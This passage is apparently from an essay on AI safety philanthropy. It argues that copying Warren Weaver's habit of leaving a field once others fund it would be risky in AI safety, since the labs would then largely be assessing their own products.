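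Weaver's exit would be the most dangerous part of his approach to copy in AI safety. Gilliam admires him for being ready to leave a field once it no longer needed him, trusting later funders to take over. This worked in biology because government and industry wanted the same knowledge that Weaver did. In AI safety, the most likely successors are the labs, and Transformer reports that US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research. If donors left once the labs were paying for most of the work, the labs would largely be assessing their own products.
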